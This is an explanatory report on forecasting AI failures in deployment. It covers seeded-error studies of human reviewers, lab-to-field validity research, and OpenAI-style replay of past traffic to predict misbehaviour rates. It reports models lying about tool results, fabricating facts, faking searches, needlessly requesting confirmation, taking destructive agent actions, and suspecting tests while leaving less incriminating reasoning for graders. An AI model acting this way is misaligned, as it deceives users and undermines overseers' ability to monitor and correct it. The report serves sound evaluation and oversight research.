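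Islam and colleagues labelled 1,268 bugs from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face. These bugs show the mistakes programmers make when they build agents, not the mistakes a working agent makes. Such sources may also be receiving fewer new bug reports, since Islam and colleagues note that developers now tend to ask an AI for help instead of posting on a forum.

Two public databases, the AIAAIC repository with 2,249 records and the AI Incident Database with 1,505, list cases in which AI systems caused harm or controversy. They are among the few sources on the consequences of AI failures, but they overlap little. Wang and colleagues found 20 incidents with "agent" in the title in the first and 16 in the second, and only six appeared in both. Capture–recapture gives an estimated total of about 53 such incidents. The true number is probably higher, because both databases miss incidents that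 were never publicly reported.

Counts from these collections can also depend heavily on how well the records were sorted. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used a classifier to assign incidents to categories of security risk. For one group of sources, nobody had measured the share of relevant incidents the classifier found for 16 of the 20 categories, so the analysis assumed roughly 1%. Suppose the classifier puts 100 incidents in a category and 30 belong there. The true total is 3,000 if those 30 are 1% of the relevant incidents, but 1,500 if they are 2%. Collections like this are good for discovering types of error that a seeded set lacks, but they are a weak basis for deciding how many of each type to plant.

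Researchers can also turn such records into seeded errors. *IBIR* (Khanfir, Koyuncu and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that reads a user's bug report, finds the code it probably concerns, and plants faults there by reversing common repairs. The researchers tried to imitate 157 real bugs, planting 100 faults for each. For 36% of the bugs, at least one planted fault was coupled to the real bug, in the strict sense that only tests that exposed the real bug detected the planted fault. With the same number of ordinary mutants, the figure was below 1%. Part of this advantage probably comes from planting faults in the right place, because the mutants were spread across the whole program. The method can imitate only bugs that a user noticed and could describe.

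## Carrying a laboratory result over to deployment

A company that samples its deployment log can learn roughly how its AI system's errors divide into types. If a study planted every type but in the wrong proportions, the company can then correct the study's overall miss rate with simple arithmetic.

### Reweighting by type

Suppose an AI assistant summarises insurance policies and employees check the summaries. Researchers plant 100 errors of each of three types. The employees catch 95% of the wrong amounts, 80% of the wrong dates and 30% of the missing exclusions, an average of 68%. In the deployment log, though, 70% of the errors are missing exclusions. The correction gives each type its natural share:

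deployment miss rate = sum over types of (share of natural errors × laboratory miss rate).

| Type of error | Laboratory miss rate | Share of natural errors | Missed, per 1,000 natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 5% | 10% | 5 |
| Wrong date | 20% | 20% | 40 |
| Missing exclusion | 70% | 70% | 490 |
| Total | | 100% | 535 |

The employees would therefore catch 46.5% of natural errors and miss 53.5%. Someone who applied the unweighted average to 1,000 natural errors would expect 317 misses instead of 535.

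Chance affects both columns of percentages. With 100 seeds of each type, the margin of error on the 53.5% miss rate is about 6.5 points, and nearly all of it comes from the missing exclusions. If the researchers had made 230 of the 300 seeds missing exclusions, the margin would have been about 4.8 points. If the company estimated the shares from 40 errors in its log, the true share of missing exclusions could be from about 55% to 82%. That alone would put the miss rate between 45% and 60%, assuming the other two types stay in the same ratio.

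### What has to stay the same

Reweighting assumes that, within each type, employees miss the same share of errors at work as they did in the study. This assumes less than a full match between the two sets of errors, but it can still be false. Knight and Ammann's planted errors varied in difficulty even within one type, and Wu and colleagues' models recognised planted arithmetic slips more easily than natural ones. Finer categories can help. For example, the company might separate exclusions that the summary contradicts from those it leaves out. But dividing 300 seeds among 12 categories leaves only 25 in each.

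*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2015) presents a general theory of when researchers can apply a causal result from an experiment to a population they can only observe. Researchers draw what they know about the two populations as a "selection diagram", with arrows from causes to effects and extra marks where the populations may differ. Before collecting any data, they can use the diagram to work out whether the result will transfer and what they need to measure in each population. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim, 2013) describes the task as deciding whether what two populations have in common overrides their differences.

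In the diagram for the insurance summaries, an arrow runs from the type of error to whether an employee misses it. If the only mark is on the type of error, the two settings differ only in their mix of errors, and reweighting by type gives the right answer. A mark on the miss means that something else, such as tiredness, changes the miss rate even for errors of the same type. The company could then reweight by both type and tiredness, but only if the study included tired employees, because otherwise it has no miss rate for them.

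Some factors need more care because the tool under study changes them. Suppose an AI critic makes employees read faster, and fast readers miss more errors. To predict the miss rate with the critic, the company should weight the study's results by how fast employees would read with the critic, not by how fast they read now.

Differences in prevalence, setting and stakes can all break the assumption:

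- Errors are usually rarer at work. The radiologists in the mammogram study were more reluctant to flag a case in the clinic than in the laboratory. If the insurance employees became more reluctant by the same amount, with no loss of skill, their detection rates would fall to about 89%, 66% and 17%, and they would miss 66% of natural errors.
- A difference in setting may affect only one type. If the software at work doesn't display the policy's dates, detection of wrong dates might fall from 80% to 10%. The overall miss rate would then be 67.5%.
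- Higher stakes could make the prediction too pessimistic. Employees who have seen a missing exclusion lead to a lawsuit may look for exclusions harder than anyone did in the study.

The company can partly test the assumption if its log contains the assistant's original drafts and the employees' corrections. If employees corrected 18 of the 40 errors in the sample, their detection rate was 45%, close to the predicted 46.5%. With so few errors, however, the true rate could be from about 31% to 60%.

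Researchers can also reweight participants, for instance if a study recruited too many novices. Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, warn that this doesn't correct for unmeasured differences. Their example is a bribery experiment that used Canadian university students in the laboratory and temporary workers in Burkina Faso in the field. They don't see how anyone could convincingly reweight the students to resemble the workers.

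### Types that nobody planted

If the study left out a type of error, the company can still calculate limits on the overall miss rate. Suppose 20% of natural errors are of unseeded types, such as summaries that mix up two customers' policies, and the other 80% divide among the three seeded types as before. The employees miss 53.5% of that 80%, which is 42.8% of all errors. The overall miss rate is therefore between 42.8%, if they catch every unseeded error, and 62.8%, if they catch none.

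In general, if u is the share of natural errors that belong to unseeded types and m is the reweighted miss rate for the rest, the overall miss rate lies between

(1 − u) × m and (1 − u) × m + u.

Planting more errors of the original three types won't narrow the gap between the limits, which is always u, but planting even a few of the missing type will. Thirty of them would give that type's miss rate to within about 18 points, and being off by that much would shift the overall rate by less than 4 points.

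Wide limits can be enough for some decisions. If a rival overseer missed 85% of the seeded types, its overall miss rate would lie between 68% and 88%. Apart from sampling error, the company could be sure that the rival was worse, however many unseeded errors each overseer missed.

### How laboratory effects compare with field effects

Companies can often test the assumption behind reweighting only weakly, so it helps to know how well laboratory results have held up in other subjects. Psychologists have the largest collection of comparisons. In *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999) gathered 38 pairs of average effects on topics including aggression, leadership and memory. Each pair had one effect from laboratory studies and one from field studies of the same question. The laboratory and field effects had a correlation of 0.73. Anonymity, for example,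 increased aggression by 0.57 standard deviations in the laboratory and 0.44 in the field. Other effects vanished in the field. Ingratiation improved people's evaluations by 0.38 standard deviations in university studies, but its field effect was −0.07.

In *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, Mitchell (2012) repeated the exercise with 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies. Without one outlier, the overall correlation was 0.71, but it varied widely by subfield and by the size of the laboratory effect.

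| Group of comparisons | Number | Correlation between laboratory and field | Effects that changed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 216 | 0.71 | 14% |
| Industrial–organisational psychology | 72 | 0.89 | 3% |
| Personality psychology | 22 | 0.83 | 5% |
| Social psychology | 80 | 0.53 | 26% |
| Large laboratory effects | 38 | 0.83 | 3% |
| Medium laboratory effects | 66 | 0.56 | 6% |
| Small laboratory effects | 112 | 0.47 | 23% |

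Without industrial–organisational psychology, which studies people at work, the overall correlation falls to 0.55. Social psychologists studied more small effects, which partly explains their lower correlation. But Mitchell also found a gap between the two subfields among effects of similar size. For small effects, the correlation was 0.53 in industrial–organisational psychology and 0.30 in social psychology. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Mitchell suggests that industrial–organisational psychologists try to bring the workplace into the laboratory, while social psychologists try to evoke the same thoughts and feelings with different materials. Mitchell advises judging external validity "finding by finding, setting by setting".

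Laboratory and field effects can be highly correlated and still differ in size. If every field effect were half its laboratory counterpart, the correlation would be 1. In Mitchell's data, laboratory and field effects were equally large on average (both were correlations of 0.17), and the average difference between them was 0.01. But the differences had a standard deviation of 0.18, so the gap for a single topic was often as large as the typical effect.

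These comparisons probably overstate how well a single seeded-error study predicts failures in deployment. Anderson and colleagues point out that averaging many studies removes the quirks of each one, and that only fairly successful lines of research attract enough studies for a meta-analysis. Coppock and Green also found a correlation of 0.73, among social-science experiments that researchers had run in parallel in the laboratory and the field, but they warn that researchers choose and publish such comparisons selectively. All of these studies compare effects, such as how much a treatment changes behaviour. A miss rate is a level, and it could change between settings even if every effect stayed the same.

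If an AI critic greatly improves detection in a seeded-error study, it will probably improve detection in deployment too. A small improvement is much less certain to carry over, since nearly a quarter of the small effects in psychology changed direction outside the laboratory.

### The dispute among economists

Economists have argued about the same problem since Levitt and List (2007) questioned experiments that seemed to show that people are generous. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, they argued that money is only one influence on behaviour in a laboratory, along with moral concerns, scrutiny by the experimenter, the context of the decision, the size of the stakes, and who volunteers.

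Their main example is an experiment that List ran with sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, although the rules didn't require it. List then sent buyers to make similar offers at a card show, where the dealers didn't know about the experiment. These dealers gave little extra quality for higher offers, unless the buyer could have the card professionally graded and might come back. The dealers had seemed fair in the laboratory partly because somebody was watching. An employee who knows that researchers are counting every missed error may likewise check more carefully than usual.

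The economist Colin Camerer replied that these differences matter less than Levitt and List suggest. According to Kessler and Vesterlund's *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (2015), he argued that researchers can change most features of a laboratory experiment to match a particular setting, and that no evidence shows that experiments designed this way fail to carry over. Camerer also reviewed six close pairs of laboratory and field studies and found general agreement. But Coppock and Green note that the standard of agreement varied, with one pair counted as agreeing because the effects had the same sign and another because they were similar in size.

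Al-Ubaydli and List (2013) argue in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* that self-selection is hard to remove from laboratory experiments, because people choose whether to take part. They cite a study of 892 economics students who were invited to an experiment. Those with less money, more free time, more academic curiosity and a habit of volunteering were more likely to turn up. Similarly, employees who volunteer for a seeded-error study might be more conscientious than their colleagues. A company can avoid this problem by planting errors in everyone's work, if the employees have agreed to it.

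Kessler and Vesterlund think the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both sides largely accept that the direction of an effect carries over, and their dispute is mostly about its size. Kessler and Vesterlund explain why direction and size differ using a framework by Falk and Heckman, in which an outcome depends on the factor under study and on everything else. The direction carries over if nothing else in the new setting reverses the factor's effect. The size carries over only under much stricter conditions. One is that the factor's effect doesn't depend on anything else.

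Suppose an AI critic raises error detection from 50% to 70% in a study. A company that expects the same 20-point gain at work has to assume that the critic helps tired employees as much as rested ones, and that it helps with subtle errors as much as with blatant ones. An effect can even reverse outside the laboratory, as some have in psychology.

Predicting what a particular person will do is harder still. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, had people divide money in several laboratory games. On another day, as the same people left the laboratory, the researchers gave them a chance to donate money or help someone. Behaviour in the games did not significantly explain any of the behaviour outside. These games are deliberately abstract, so how well someone checks a realistic document may predict their performance at work much better.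 Still, a company shouldn't use a reviewer's study score to decide on a promotion without first comparing such scores with performance at work.

List has since defended laboratory experiments, arguing in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) that they measure different quantities from field experiments, so a difference between their results doesn't prove that either is wrong. List also cites research which found that results vary more with the design and analysis of a study than with the people in it. Allowing for this variation roughly doubled the usual margins of error. If the same were true of seeded-error studies, the margin in the insurance example would grow from 6.5 points to about 13.

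### Experiments that were never meant to give a rate

Many laboratory experiments don't need to resemble deployment because they weren't designed to predict it. Mook's *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) argues that psychologists often test a theory's predictions about what should happen in the laboratory, or show that something can happen even if it rarely does. Criticising such an experiment for being artificial misses its purpose. In the probe experiments by Becker and colleagues, for example, people search for a letter T among similar shapes. Nobody does this task for a job, but it could still help explain why extra targets improve people's searches.

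Mook adds that artificial conditions can make a conclusion stronger. Suppose researchers tell reviewers that a document contains an error, give them unlimited time and pay them to find it. These conditions all make the task easier than it would be in ordinary work, so if most reviewers still miss the error, they would very probably miss it in ordinary work too.

Camerer made a similar defence of experiments that look for general principles. Kessler and Vesterlund accept only part of it, arguing that a general principle has to apply in other settings with similar features. The effect found in a study of a mechanism therefore still has to go in the same direction in those settings, even if its size doesn't matter.

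### Errors, people and models that change

To calculate the limits for unseeded types, the company needs to know how common those types are, but it can't count types of error it has never seen. The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough figure for their share of errors by dividing the number of types that appeared exactly once in a sample by the total number of errors in it. If 4 of the 40 errors in a sample were the only examples of their types, about 10% of further errors will be of types that the sample didn't contain. In the insurance example, that share would put the miss rate between about 48% and 58%. But the estimate assumes that the system and its users stay the same. If the company lets the assistant send emails, the assistant may make mistakes that no earlier log could contain.

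Users may also change their behaviour to take advantage of errors. Levitt and List note that outside the laboratory, sophisticated people try to exploit the mistakes of those they deal with. They compare their argument to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a pattern in past behaviour may disappear when a new policy changes people's incentives. In the insurance example, customers might discover that the assistant often leaves out exclusions and word their questions to encourage this, hoping to use the summary in a dispute. If missing exclusions rose from 70% to 90% of errors, with the other two types sharing the rest equally, the miss rate would rise from 53.5% to 64% even if employees checked just as well as before.

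Overseers also adapt. Once employees learn that they overlook 70% of missing exclusions, they will probably check for them more carefully and may spend less time on dates. The study would then have changed the miss rates it measured. That may be good for the company, but the old rates would no longer apply.

An update to the AI model can change both the mix of errors and how hard they are to catch. Suppose a new version of the assistant makes no errors in amounts and half as many in dates, but leaves out just as many exclusions. For every 1,000 errors the old version made, the new one makes 800, and the employees miss 510 of them instead of 535. The miss rate rises from 53.5% to 64% even though fewer errors get through. A company that tracked only the miss rate would think the update had made things worse.

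That calculation still assumes that the remaining errors are as easy to find as before. A better model may make more convincing mistakes, or people may check it less because it is usually right. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 nurses judged whether patients would soon need emergency care. Accurate AI predictions improved their judgements by 50–60%. When the AI was badly wrong, their performance collapsed, even when the AI's explanation didn't support its prediction. The researchers recommend testing people with AI that performs well, moderately and badly. A company that did this would have some idea how its employees might respond to a better or worse model, though not to a new kind of mistake.

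If the overseer is an AI model, updating it can change every miss rate at once, but the company can test the new version on the old planted errors, perhaps in an afternoon. Repeating a study with human reviewers takes much longer. If a company needs six weeks to sample its log, plant matching errors and test its employees, but updates its assistant every month, each estimate will apply to a version the company has already replaced.

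## Predicting failures by replaying deployment traffic

Before a company updates its AI assistant, it can have the new version answer requests that customers have already sent, and count the mistakes. OpenAI uses this method, known here as replay, to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, and calls it deployment simulation.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, released between August 2025 and March 2026. They compared forecasts for the last three with what those models did after release.

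### The five steps

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest, including the old model's answer.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Run an automated audit of the new answers to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each kind on the list, fix a grader, which is a language model with written instructions for recognising that behaviour. The share of answers it flags is the forecast.
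5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare.

Eleven of the list's 20 categories were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty or evasion, such as lying about what a tool had returned. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, Codex, conversations with attachments and users who had not let OpenAI use their data, so the forecasts don't cover them.

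GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for genuine ones, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

Each replay stops after one answer, so it doesn't show how the user would have responded. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns. But a one-answer replay can't show errors that build up over several of the new model's own answers.

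### How good the forecasts were

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. For nine categories of disallowed content, Williams and colleagues compared replay with Challenging Prompts, a set of OpenAI tests built from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%) and Challenging Prompts 7 times (54%).

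Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties, because the extremism test found no violations by any of the models and so predicted no change each time. That is a weakness in the test, but it differs from predicting the wrong direction. Without extremism, replay predicts the direction correctly in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. Across all 27 cases, including small changes, replay is correct in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. Replay is probably better at predicting direction, but by a smaller margin than 92% to 54%.

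OpenAI reports that its forecasts of the actual rates had a median error of 1.5-fold. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 answers, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The forecasts and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but even a crude forecast would correlate well because some of the behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

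Here are some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

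Replay almost exactly predicted the tripling of lies about tools. Its worst forecast, 21 times too low, was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The behaviour tripled from GPT-5.2's real rate, whereas the forecast implied that it would nearly vanish.

Before looking at the results, Williams and colleagues committed to testing whether replay beats the assumption that nothing will change. Replay failed the test because its average score was no better (p = 0.66), although it was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. The score measures how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were true, so large misses on common behaviours count most. Replay would have had the better average without one category, fabricated facts, so the result is closer to a tie than a loss.

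Replay was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI's announcement reports replay's advantage over the baselines only for categories that changed. This favours replay, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least 1.5-fold in every one of those categories. Also, nobody can know before release which categories will change that much. Still, a team that always assumes no change will never get a warning, whereas replay correctly warned about lying.

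The GPT-5.4 forecasts also weren't finished before the model's release. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on March 6, 2026, then improved their software and registered a second set on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. After seeing the results, they corrected an error that had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was. Replay's estimates were still better on average than those from Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but the team says this result shouldn't count as confirmation.

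The audit in step 3 has succeeded once, when Williams and colleagues later audited a replay of the GPT-5.1 release and found calculator hacking, which first appeared in that model. They found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. If the audit catches everything that occurs at least ten times in the sample of 700,000, any new kind is probably rarer than about 3 in 100,000. The only evidence for that assumption is that the audit caught calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

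### Where the errors came from

A replay forecast can be wrong because users start having different conversations, or because the replay software doesn't behave like the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran one more replay after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own conversations. Let A be its misbehaviour rate when it answers GPT-5.2's old conversations, B its rate when it answers its own, and C its real rate. Then

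A / C = (A / B) × (B / C).

A / C is the full error. A / B is the part due to the change in conversations, since the model and software are the same in both. B / C is the part due to the environment, since the model and conversations are the same in both. These two parts can offset each other. If the change in conversations makes a forecast two times too high and the environment makes it three times too low, the forecast is only 1.5 times too low.

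The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had behaved exactly like the real product, the worst forecast would have been off by about 2.5-fold. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by 21-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated the replayed answers and the software that runs ChatGPT.

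A company can use the same method to find out why a seeded-error study gives the wrong miss rate. Suppose reviewers miss 20% of seeded errors in a laboratory, 25% of natural errors in the same laboratory, and 50% of natural errors at work. Better seeds could close only 5 points of the 30-point gap, because the other 25 come from the working conditions. Mahmud compared seeded and natural errors in the laboratory, and Evans and colleagues made a comparison similar to the one between the laboratory and work. A study that made both comparisons would show whether to spend money on more realistic errors or on more realistic working conditions.

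OpenAI's result may not hold elsewhere, because people probably used GPT-5.4 much as they had used GPT-5.2. When a company gives its assistant a new ability, the resulting change in conversations could become the main source of error in the predictions. Failure rates also change while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this. They suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

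### Replaying agents

An AI agent is harder to replay than a chatbot, because it acts on files and services that have changed since the original run. Restoring them all to their original state may be impossible. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the replay is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the result of each action. They took about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4, and replayed the final turn of each with GPT-5.5. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the real and simulated versions and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the record of the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past actions and their results, and read-only access to network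 services. With all four, the judge picked the simulated version 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing.

A simulated run can look real to a judge and still lead the agent to behave differently than it would in a real run. A better check is to replay GPT-5.4 on its own runs and compare how often it misbehaves with how often it did originally. OpenAI describes the two rates as matching "just about, within error bars".

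OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that replay predicted more severe misbehaviour from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5. "Severe" here means actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When OpenAI's own staff used the new model, monitoring found an increase of similar size. This is some evidence that replay can predict failures, but the forecast didn't rely only on old data, because some of the replayed runs came from staff using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

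OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a larger comparison, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each replayed the same 54,218 Codex tasks. Graders flagged severe misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's. Astra's count was 53% lower, or roughly 30% to 70% lower allowing for chance.

Astra also voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original runs, which came from a mixture of models. A reply to Williams and colleagues' online forum post suggests that models mention tests when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. A simulator that gets such details wrong could therefore prompt more suspicion. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, so voiced suspicion doesn't explain the fall, though unvoiced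 suspicion might.

### Graders can miss errors too

The graders read the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's. If, hypothetically, the graders caught 80% of Sol's severe misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's, the true counts would be about 91 and 57, a fall of 38% instead of 53%. OpenAI's tests suggest that highly destructive actions are usually recognisable without the reasoning, but comparing two models still requires knowing the graders' miss rate for each.

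False alarms also inflate the estimates, because most of these behaviours are very rare. If a behaviour occurs in 5 of every 100,000 answers and the grader wrongly flags one answer in 10,000, it will report about 15 cases in that many answers, of which 10 are false. The grader will make the same mistakes after release, so the forecast will match the later measurement even though both are three times too high. Step 5 therefore checks whether a team can predict its grader's output, and the team needs other evidence that the grader is right.

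Changing the graders or the software can also prevent a fair comparison between forecasts and real rates. OpenAI published replay estimates for GPT-5.5 before the model's release, but acknowledges in the GPT-5.6 card that it then changed its software too much to compare them fairly with the real rates. It instead reports how closely a replay of GPT-5.5 matched the model's own real conversations. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. This tests the software but doesn't forecast a new model's behaviour, so the fullest public comparison of forecasts with later rates is still the one for GPT-5.4.

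### Replay without private logs

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private ones. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

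Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examined this test more closely and with more models. For 95% of the forecasts, the error was at most about 11-fold in either direction. Errors in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished work, were about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. WildChat is a poor source for these six because its conversations are short and seldom involve tools. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

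Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Sheahan and Carroll found that removing it raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but roughly tripled the average error for concealed uncertainty. It is hard to tell that a model is hiding its doubts if they appear only in its reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll also had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything misaligned. For the 11 models that had also been tested with Petri, the automated auditing tool, the WildChat and Petri rankings agreed almost perfectly. But nobody checked either ranking against real conversations with models from companies other than OpenAI. They admit that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI models. A second judge produced nearly the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model.

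No other company seems to have published replay forecasts alongside the rates it measured after release, but Anthropic has run a related test. *Claude Code*, a summary of part of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic took real internal coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, cut them off just before that action, and had newer models continue. Mythos Preview acted destructively 18–25% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 40–48% of the time, according to a companion summary, *Reckless Agentic Behavior*. This is a good way to compare models at dangerous moments, but it can't predict how often they will do damage in ordinary use, because Anthropic chose only sessions that had gone wrong.

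Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has instead built an artificial setting that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. An outside evaluator can do this without access to private logs, but has to guess what the agent's real tasks would be. For now, the evidence that replay predicts failures in deployment comes almost entirely from the company that developed the method.

### Combining replay with seeded errors

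A company needs both replay and seeding to predict failures. Replay can measure how often the system errs, which seeding leaves out, but not how often those errors are missed.

The insurance company from the earlier example could combine them before it updates its assistant. Its employees missed 5% of the wrong amounts, 20% of the wrong dates and 70% of the missing exclusions that researchers planted. Suppose the company replays 10,000 old requests with the new version, and careful judges find 10 wrong amounts, 40 wrong dates and 150 missing exclusions. The employees would be expected to miss

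(10 × 0.05) + (40 × 0.20) + (150 × 0.70) = 113.5

errors, or about 114 per 10,000 summaries. Mistakes in the two studies multiply. If the new version really errs 1.5 times as often as the replay suggests, and employees at work miss 1.3 times as many errors as in the study, about 221 errors will get through.

The company can also use the replay to improve the second study. Before the release, it could give its employees the summaries containing the 200 natural errors that the judges found, mixed with correct summaries, and see whether the old miss rates still hold. The company would then not need to invent seeds that match the log, though the set would lack any errors that the judges overlooked.

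Replay is of little use for the rarest errors. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and a company with only 10,000 old requests to replay will be limited to far more common behaviour. Researchers can, however, plant as many rare errors as they like. OpenAI's graders have a category above "severe", for misbehaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI reports that the graders have used it only for false alarms and for artificial cases made to test them. Replay has produced no real example of such misbehaviour, so the only way to find out whether the graders would notice it is to plant one.
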